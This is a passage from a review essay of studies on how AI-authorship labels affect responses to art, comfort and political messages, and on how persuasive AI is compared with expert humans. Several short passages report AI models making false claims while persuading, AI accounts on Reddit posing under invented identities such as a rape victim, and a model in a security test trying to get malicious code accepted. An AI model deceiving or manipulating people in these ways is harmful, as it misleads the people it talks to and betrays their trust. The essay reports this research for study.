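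A cue to an artwork's meaning can affect viewers' interest more than the author label does. In *Where does the bias begin?* (2026), artworks labeled as AI-made scored 4.67 for interest and those labeled as human-made scored 4.90. Adding a cue to the work's meaning raised interest from 4.51 to 5.06, more than twice the effect of the label. The cue also reduced the gap in liking between the two labels. If people enjoy AI art less partly because they don't try to interpret it, a good caption might restore much of the lost enjoyment.

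### Sexual photographs that people thought were artificial

Pornography is a common example of a human superstimulus, and AI can generate bodies to any specification. But *Real is the new sexy* (Marini, Ansani and colleagues, 2024) found that people reported less arousal when they thought a picture was artificial.

The researchers showed each participant 60 photographs of models in underwear or swimsuits. All the photographs were real, but the researchers told participants that AI had made some of them. In the first study, 57 people rated how sexually arousing each picture was and, in a separate task, how likely it was to be real. People were more aroused by the pictures they thought were real. Believing a picture was real may have increased their arousal, or they may have taken their arousal as a sign that it was real. In the second study, the researchers controlled what 108 people were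 told by labelling each picture as real or AI-generated. Participants again rated the pictures labelled as real more arousing.

The participants in the first study were heterosexual adults with an average age of 28, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, who rated their arousal on a six-point scale. Self-reports may exaggerate the label effect, but the evidence is mixed. Marini and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which viewers reported a stronger emotional impact from film clips when the clips were presented as documentary rather than fiction, though their bodily arousal didn't differ significantly. Other experiments with unpleasant pictures did find weaker bodily responses to supposed fakes.

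The study also can't rule out a sexual superstimulus, because its photographs showed ordinary professional models rather than bodies that a generator had exaggerated. A label might reduce the response to an exaggerated image and still leave it stronger than the response to a real one. To test this, researchers would have to show both kinds of picture under both labels.

### Comfort from a machine

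Studies of comforting messages have tested both the effect of who wrote them and the effect of who readers think wrote them. People tend to prefer the messages AI writes, but they value them less when they think AI wrote them.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four studies with 556 people in total. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and had GPT-4 reply to each. For the first two studies, ten people recruited online also wrote replies, and the researchers used the replies from the five who seemed most compassionate. For the other two, five crisis-line responders in Toronto wrote the human replies. Participants read a human and an AI reply to each account and rated how compassionate each reply was, from 1 to 5.

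The table shows how far the AI replies led. The labels were always true.

| Study | People | Human writers | AI lead without labels | AI lead with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Best five of ten online recruits | 0.58 | Not tested |
| 2 | 197 | Best five of ten online recruits | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 247 | Crisis-line responders | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 58 | Crisis-line responders | Not tested | 0.50 |

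For the first study, Ovsyannikova and colleagues report an effect size of 0.73, which is the average difference between the two kinds of reply divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. Dividing by the spread of the scores themselves gives about 1.0. The lead is large by either measure, and it was larger for sad accounts than for happy ones.

True labels cut the AI replies' lead over human ones by about 0.4 points in both studies that tested them. The experiments can't show how much of that drop came from a penalty for the AI label and how much from a bonus for the human one. The AI replies still stayed ahead. In the third study, participants thought the AI reply was better in 74 per cent of cases without labels and 62 per cent with them.

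Beating crisis-line responders is less impressive than it sounds, because these volunteers train to help distressed people over the telephone, where they can listen, ask questions and use their tone of voice. Writing a short note to an imaginary stranger is a different skill, and the responders did no better at it than the five chosen recruits. The raters also judged replies to somebody else's troubles rather than receiving comfort themselves.

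The content of the AI replies may explain much of their success. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) sorted comforting language into ten tactics, such as validating a person's feelings or paraphrasing what they said. It compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people. Between 83 and 90 per cent of the AI replies matched a single template, a set sequence of tactics, while the human replies were more varied. In Ovsyannikova's fourth study, raters gave AI higher marks for this kind of behaviour. The largest gap was for caring, which covered expressing concern and offering support (*d* = 1.02).

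This is the closest parallel to Tinbergen's striped rod in the research on comfort. The models' replies include all the signs by which people recognise a sympathetic listener, in order, every time, while human writers usually leave some out. But the raters were judging how compassionate the replies were, and people can recognise compassion without feeling comforted. The formula might also become less effective once a person has received it many times.

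*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply labelled as coming from a person or an AI. AI had written all of the replies. Participants who thought a person had replied found the message more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions.

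The label has a modest effect. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) gives the original figures for one of the studies, in which 725 people waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote an answer. The effect size was 0.34 for empathy and 0.43 for a sense of shared warmth and trust. Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found effect sizes of 0.47 and 0.37 respectively. In her main test, replies labelled as human scored 9.15 out of 10 for empathy and those labelled as AI scored 8.46, so even people who thought they were talking to a machine rated its empathy highly.

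The benefit of AI wording and the harm of an AI label can cancel out. Ovsyannikova and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment that used true and false labels for both AI and human replies. AI replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. When all the labels were true, people felt equally heard by both. In the Toronto studies, AI replies still did better than human ones under true labels. This may be because bystanders care less than recipients about whether a real person is replying.

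People also choose human replies more often than AI ones. *The AI Empathy Paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, reports that participants in four studies led by Joshua Wenger chose to receive a human reply over one from ChatGPT 57 to 62 per cent of the time, yet rated the AI replies higher when they read them. The website describes the margin as wide, although around four in ten choices were for ChatGPT. Nautilus reports a more extreme result from Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, in which 40 per cent of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human response, though probably few would have done so in practice.

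### Political arguments with an AI label

Labels seem to matter much less when the message is an argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as importing medicines or letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

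Support rose by an average of 9.74 percentage points. It rose 1.04 points less among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. The AI label and no label had almost the same effect (a difference of 0.11 points in favour of the AI label). The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

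The result wasn't significant, but the study was large enough to limit the size of any effect it could have missed. The published standard error implies that individual changes in support had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The AI label therefore reduced persuasion by a *d* of about 0.06, and the upper limit of the confidence interval is about 0.18. That upper limit is about half of the 0.34 that Rubin's team found for empathy. The comparison is rough because the scales measure different things, but it suggests that sample size alone doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

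The experiment doesn't rule out a weak label effect. About 5 per cent of people with the AI label and 11 per cent with the human label didn't believe it. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded them, the difference between the two labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of significance. Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.1 points. The team also chose policies on which few people hold firm views. No group read an unrelated text, so some of the 9.74 points may come from asking the same question twice, though this doesn't affect the comparison between labels.

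### Why an argument might survive its label

A comforting message works partly as evidence about its sender. When a person writes "I'm so sorry, that must have been awful", the message is evidence that they have paid attention and care. The same words from a machine don't provide that evidence. By contrast, readers can assess for themselves an argument that importing medicines would lower prices, and the argument is no weaker if a machine wrote it.

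Some of the evidence supports this account. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised shared emotion and care. In Zhao's replication, the label clearly lowered ratings of feeling and caring, but had a smaller, non-significant effect on ratings of understanding. People apparently accept that a machine can understand their problem but doubt that it cares. Awe, like comfort, may depend on believing that there is a person behind the work, if White is right that it depends on looking for another person's meaning.

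Gallegos and colleagues offer much the same explanation for their result. They had asked GPT-4o for evidence and expert endorsement, which people can find credible whoever the author is. They expect an AI label would weaken a personal, human-sounding appeal more. For example, a story about a sick child who can't afford her medicine loses much of its force if the child doesn't exist.

A simpler explanation is that the label in the persuasion study was flattering. It described the author as an expert AI model, which people may well think knows a good deal about drug prices. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a review of 163 studies which proposes that people's preferences depend on how capable they think AI is and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment. The review itself, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, reports that people prefer humans by a *d* of 0.50 when AI doesn't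 seem more capable or the task seems personal. Policy analysis meets both conditions for preferring AI, but consolation does not, because it calls for personal treatment.

Researchers could test both explanations in one experiment. If the content matters, an AI label should weaken a personal story about drug prices but not a statistical case for the same policy, even when both are labeled with the word "expert". If the flattering description matters, the plain label "written by AI" should weaken the statistical case too.

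### Content without a label

A label can only protect people who see it. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that the European Union's AI Act requires those who deploy AI-generated content to label it, while two American bills with similar aims, introduced in 2023, failed to pass. Without a label, people are poor at working out who wrote a message. When Gallegos and colleagues gave one group AI-written messages without naming the author, 31 per cent thought AI had written the message, 39 per cent thought a person had, and the rest were unsure.

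Labelling a message as AI-written weakens its emotional effect, which favours people who hide their use of AI. The research on comfort suggests that the most effective message is one that AI has written but the reader believes a person wrote. A fraudster who courts lonely people online with generated messages can therefore benefit from AI's wording without the label reducing its effect. The label mostly weakens messages from people who are honest about using AI, and they are the least likely to abuse it.

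Suspicion offers some protection when labels are missing, but people also suspect genuine human work. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected a supposedly human correspondent of using AI felt less empathy and support from the reply. Zhao found a weaker tendency in the same direction, which could have been due to chance in her smaller sample. The photographs in the sexual-image study were all real, but doubting them was still associated with weaker arousal. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry warns that if people come to assume that AI writes every message, the sense of sincerity may start to disappear, along with the emotional connection.

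The Debrief describes a study in which disclosing the use of AI made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. If the result holds, labels meant to make readers cautious could make them worse at judging what to trust.

The label effect may not last. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21. The aversion has shrunk over time, especially for judgements of competence, where it was close to zero in the most recent studies. Feelings have changed too, but some aversion remains. Most of these studies concern AI as an adviser or a service, so they are only weak evidence about paintings and condolences. The trend also comes from comparing different experiments across the years, and the newer ones may have used better AI or asked easier questions.

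De Rooij found that younger people were less biased against AI art. In *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026), he compares the reaction to early hostility towards photography and thinks it may be temporary. He also points out that many experiments present AI as an artist working alone, when real artists mostly use it as a tool. This may have provoked a stronger reaction than people would have in a gallery. Online experiments did show more bias than those in laboratories and galleries.

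The label effect shows less sign of fading for comforting messages. Zhao ran her replication in late 2025, when chatbots were already familiar to many people, and found an effect on empathy at least as large as the original. But her participants each received only one reply, from a stranger. People who talk to the same companion chatbot for months can become attached to it while knowing it is artificial, so a label may matter most at the first meeting.

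## AI against expert human persuaders

AI-written arguments keep most of their persuasive effect when labeled as AI-written, but the language models available up to early 2025 were, on average, only about as persuasive as people. Newer models have been more persuasive than campaign advertisements, champion debaters and professional fundraisers in experiments, apparently by providing far more information in a conversation. Researchers disagree about how much influence this advantage gives AI outside experiments, where people can ignore it.

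### Older models and mixed opponents

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that directly compared AI with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and used models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average difference in persuasiveness was almost zero (*g* = 0.02, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

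The results varied widely, and chance explains only about a quarter of that variation. This is unsurprising, because the studies had little in common. Some tested a single short message and others a live conversation, on subjects from vaccination to immigration. Two of the 12 results measured only how persuasive people thought a message was, not whether it changed their minds. The human persuasion used for comparison ranged from paid participants in a live chat to a campaign video, so "as persuasive as a human" meant different things in different studies.

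Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, format and topic. No factor was significant alone, but together they accounted for 82 per cent of the differences between studies. That figure is not very reliable, because the analysis fitted five coefficients to only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting. The analysis also estimated that the GPT-3 family was more persuasive than GPT-4 when format and topic were held equal, which is hard to believe.

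Models of that generation could already compete with skilled human persuaders. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), an experiment with 4,955 people, GPT-4's written messages were about as persuasive as those of human experts, and more persuasive on some issues. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 formal debates, winning 51.2 per cent of them and ranking sixth of the 21 contestants. However, independent raters chose the winners, and a debater can impress a judge without changing the judge's opinion.

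### Campaign advertisements

Nearly half the people in the meta-analysis came from one project, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). It compared chatbots with political campaign videos. In the first experiment, one group chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting undocumented immigrants pay the same lower college fees as state residents, while another watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

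Newer models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison in August 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On the college-fees question, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. Grok 4 had the smallest effect of the four models, at 18.8 points.

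The minimum-wage result is less reliable because a technical fault showed a blank page to the people who should have seen the advertisement. The team instead borrowed an estimate from the earlier project and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. A second experiment in November 2025 tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but had no human comparison.

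The advertisements were also much shorter than the chats. A minute of ordinary speech contains about 150 words, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words per conversation. They had written only about 260 to 280 in the earlier project, where they tied. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation with a current chatbot persuades more than a short film does. A person with the same time to talk and the chance to answer objections might have done as well.

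### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human experts using the same chat interface. Their four experiments, run with the UK's AI Security Institute, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

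The human persuaders had strong incentives and plenty of help:

- The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 contestants in a four-round persuasion tournament.
- The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and practised on real participants.
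- The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour.

Everyone in these groups could win up to £1,000. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were prompted to persuade by providing information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had found this to be the most effective prompt they tested in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*.

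The table gives the results, in percentage points on the agreement scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Human effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. (The analysis that produced the 4.1 puts AI's lead over the same debaters before coaching at 6.0, not 4.6, so the gap narrowed more than the table suggests.)

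Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater, and even the largest was 4.0 points below the AI average. AI was the most persuasive on all ten policies. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the human group.

The 4.6-point lead is modest but real. If opinion shifts varied about as much as in the label experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, where the standard deviation was about 16 points, the lead corresponds to an effect size of roughly 0.3. That is well above 0.09, the upper limit of the meta-analysis's confidence interval.

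The setting suited AI, though. The human persuaders had to type, whereas canvassers usually work face to face and debaters speak. The software also stopped the persuaders from pasting in text, to keep out AI-written answers, and from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker texting voters can paste in prepared text and type while waiting. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that AI won but calls set-ups of this kind quite contrived.

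### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each to write. AI replied with 294 words in less than a second. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' pace and adjusted their prompts daily to keep their average message about as long as the debaters'. These restricted persuaders were 4.2 points less effective than the unrestricted ones. The difference between them and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

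| | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Replies per conversation | Checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 4.6 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | about 12 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | about 37 |

Multiplying the columns gives about 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 280 for the coached debaters. If this is a superstimulus, it is more like the giant egg that a goose rolls with extra vigour than the gull chicks' striped rod, because the AI supplied an unusually large amount of an ordinary ingredient of persuasion. Its advantage disappeared when that amount was close to the human level.

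Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasion depends mainly on claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they are true. They used software to extract the claims, then compared the average number with the average persuasive effect in 13 groups of conversations. Claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups. After they adjusted for it, AI had no clear remaining advantage over people.

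The 89 per cent figure is less conclusive than it looks. It describes group averages, which hide most of the differences between individual conversations, and only four of the groups were human. Groups that made more claims generally also wrote more and replied faster. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, but nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make many or few claims while keeping everything else the same.

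The debaters' own figures also fit the theory poorly. Coaching raised their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies about 4.6 afterwards. The restricted AI made 12 but persuaded no better. The unrestricted AI made 37, about three times as many, and was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted AI. If claims worked the same way for everyone, the restricted AI should have beaten the coached debaters by three or four points. Either the debaters' claims were better chosen, or something else about the unrestricted AI's long, instant replies made it more persuasive.

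The research on campaign advertisements raises another doubt. Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of their conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Conversations that made more use of named sources and numbers did not shift opinions more. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, was most strongly linked to persuasion, but a chatbot may do this mostly when the other person already seems to agree. The ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made. Still, telling the chatbots to focus on information produced no overall gain, and for GPT-5 it cut the effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

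Even if claims are what persuade people, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. Both are close to informing people. But people might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them, and an AI that exploited this would be bypassing their judgement. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

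The results on accuracy are worrying. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants were also very poor at detecting false claims: the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied. False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

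### Stronger arguments or a warmer partner

After each conversation, participants rated their partner on 100-point scales. Restricting the AI lowered its ratings by about 11.8 points each for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned. Ratings for feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and for enjoyment by 6.4. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for the information account, because the two informational ratings fell most.

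But the other two ratings fell by more than half as much. A partner limited to three sentences every minute and a half seems less understanding as well as less informative, so the restriction doesn't separate the effect of information from that of warmth. People may also give higher ratings on every measure to whoever has just convinced them.

The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. In the donation experiment, participants found AI more empathetic than the professional canvassers, and more enjoyable to talk to. AI could therefore have been more persuasive partly because it seemed kinder, just as GPT-4's comforting messages seemed more compassionate than those of crisis-line responders. To separate the effect of warmth from that of the number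 of claims, researchers would have to vary the two independently.

### Real donations

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Each of 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about an unrelated topic. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

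People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is much more certain (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

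Linch objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may reveal little about ordinary donations. This seems right, because participants were deciding about money they had just received, whereas canvassers normally ask strangers to give their own money. The contest also tested the canvassers' experience against a strategy chosen from earlier experiments, which was to have Claude explain what individual donations achieve.

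The ratings don't explain why Claude raised more than the canvassers. Participants rated it higher on all seven tactics the researchers asked about, including arousing emotion. The largest gap was in helping people plan how they would act, rather than in providing information, which Claude had been instructed to do. These uniformly higher ratings seem to reflect general approval, so the experiment gives little support to either an emotional or an informational explanation.

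### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the team contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the policies they had discussed. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI kept about 14 per cent of its original effect, and its lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. The donation effect was no longer detectable when participants received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation.

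Earlier studies that measured the effect sooner found that more of it remained. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57 per cent of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, as did almost the same share of the video's. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on a study of election campaigns, reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month. The issues and measures differed, but the results suggest that most of the change wears off within a year.

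The effect that remained after ten months suggests that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep doing so. The follow-up also counts against the idea that AI merely overwhelms people with text before they can think of objections. Psychologists expect opinions formed with little thought to fade faster, and AI's effect faded no faster than the human one. However, the follow-up survey wasn't part of the original registered plan, and the remaining effect of 1.9 points is so small that it is hard to compare how fast the two effects faded.

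### Reach and attention

Every participant in these experiments was paid for their attention, but real campaigns have to attract it. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin, who also worked on the expert contest, argues that researchers worry too much about how persuasive a message is and too little about how many people see it. A message's total effect is its reach multiplied by its effect per person. Reach usually matters more to the total because popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

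Chen and colleagues found it hard to get people to talk to a political chatbot. Their advertisement on Meta's platforms offered $1 for a conversation, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages. If each of those conversations had moved a person by 12.9 points, the average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement would have been 0.11 points. With elite debaters instead of the AI, and a shift of 8.3 points per conversation, the average would have been 0.07 points. Doubling the number of people who chatted would have increased the average shift far more than using the AI instead of debaters.

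The same team estimated that AI costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. To get these figures, they assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its experimental effect in real life, but that advertising would keep only 1 per cent. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked; the median was 14 per cent. With the median, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than AI. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's real-world effect.

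Other sceptics reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will still consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting people's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to these models, but finds no real-world evidence of their persuasive power. Linch places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, giving more weight to its limited impact so far than to the experiments.

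A lack of visible effects is weak evidence, however. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation like those in the expert contest, and 1.9 points of the effect remained months later, average opinion would move by about 0.02 points, which is too little for any poll to detect. A shift that small would hardly ever matter, so undetected effects are a concern only if these conversations become much more common.

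Because AI can hold long conversations at little cost, it could increase both the number of people exposed to persuasion and how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A campaign has to pay for people's attention, but the company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention and decides which positions the chatbot will argue for. Campaigns also send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and AI could answer every reply without additional staff.

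Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich had AI accounts post on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98 per cent of human users. They also used invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim. The forum's members are unusually open to persuasion, but they chose to read the replies without being paid.

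Reaching a large audience matters little to a fraudster or spy who needs to persuade only one person. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and of state-linked workers using it to build false identities. In one of AISI's own security tests, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI cautions that such cases don't show how effective AI influence is.

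The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of repeated conversations. The effect of one conversation mostly fades within months, but people who use a chatbot every day could hear the same view many times. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. The expert contest can't test this because its persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. No experiment has yet compared an AI that someone has confided in for a year with a human friend.

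## Emotional and factual appeals in AI conversations

The expert contest could not separate the effects of an AI's information and its warmth, because the two varied together. Other researchers have told AI models which kinds of appeal to use or avoid, and compared the results. Factual appeals change opinions and beliefs more than stories or emotional appeals do, but they are no better at getting people to sign petitions or give money. In all these experiments, a model improvised its emotional appeals on instruction, so they may be much weaker than appeals selected for their effect on people's feelings.

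### Stories and information in political conversations

The largest comparison is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They report 76,977 participants in three experiments, but many people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. Participants were British adults, who each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions for an average of nine minutes. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

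The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt was just to be as persuasive as possible, and it raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. The table compares the other seven prompts with the basic one.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Difference from the basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present plenty of facts and evidence | +2.29 |
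| Mega | Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Use the rhetoric of parliamentary debates | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position with the person's moral values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 |

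None of these is a purely emotional appeal. Storytelling comes closest, and it worked no better than the basic prompt. The information prompt was 2.3 points more persuasive than the basic prompt. The published standard errors imply that opinions after the chat, adjusted for earlier opinions, had a standard deviation of about 16 points, so this is a small effect of about 0.14 standard deviations.

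AI may be at a particular disadvantage when telling stories. The prompt asked for personal experiences, which a language model doesn't have, and the consent form told participants that they might be talking to an AI. Gallegos and colleagues expected an AI label to weaken personal appeals for much the same reason. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that storytelling and deep canvassing might work better when people use them. Tailoring the conversation to each person's views and background, another common worry, added only 0.43 points.

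Appeals to facts can include false claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information prompt, 62 per cent of its claims passed an automated fact-check, compared with 78 per cent under the other prompts. The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people, though. When the team told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Still, the most persuasive models gave people less reliable information when they concentrated on facts.

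### Signing a petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured action as well as opinion in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Signing meant opening a separate page, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation. Conversations about the petition raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group that talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

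In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people for each. For the emotional strategy, they told the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage by using vivid images, the viewpoint of the people affected and talk of injustice.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Use any or none of the strategies below | 23.7 |
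| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting not acting | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
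| Information on impact | Show what individual actions achieve | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information on the issue | Give facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

The ranges come from the paper's ranking of the strategies. The overall average of 19.7 implies that the four middle strategies averaged about 19 points, so emotional activation was probably a little better than information on the issue and a little worse than helping people plan. But the margin of error for comparing any two strategies is roughly four points, so either difference could be due to chance. The emotional prompt seemed to work as intended, because after the conversations people generally gave their highest ratings to whichever feeling or thought the strategy had targeted. Stirring emotion was evidently one of several adequate ways to get signatures.

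Information on the issue changed attitudes much more than other prompts did. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts, but the two were about equally effective at getting signatures. In the second, it had the largest effect on attitudes and the smallest on signing. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the rise in signing came mostly from existing supporters, who had less need of evidence and may only have needed prompting.

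Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour, because the strategies and models that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two outcomes was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both figures are very imprecise because they are based on so few points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second, about −0.6 to 0.8, is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The results for the information prompt are better evidence, since it ranked at one end for attitude change and at the other for signatures.

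The experiments also do not show how much of the 19.7 points came from persuasion of any kind, because no group had an AI that simply described the petition and asked for a signature. Hearing about a sympathetic cause might account for much of the effect, which would explain why different strategies gave similar results. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and emotion might matter more, or less, for more demanding actions.

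### Conspiracy beliefs with and without facts

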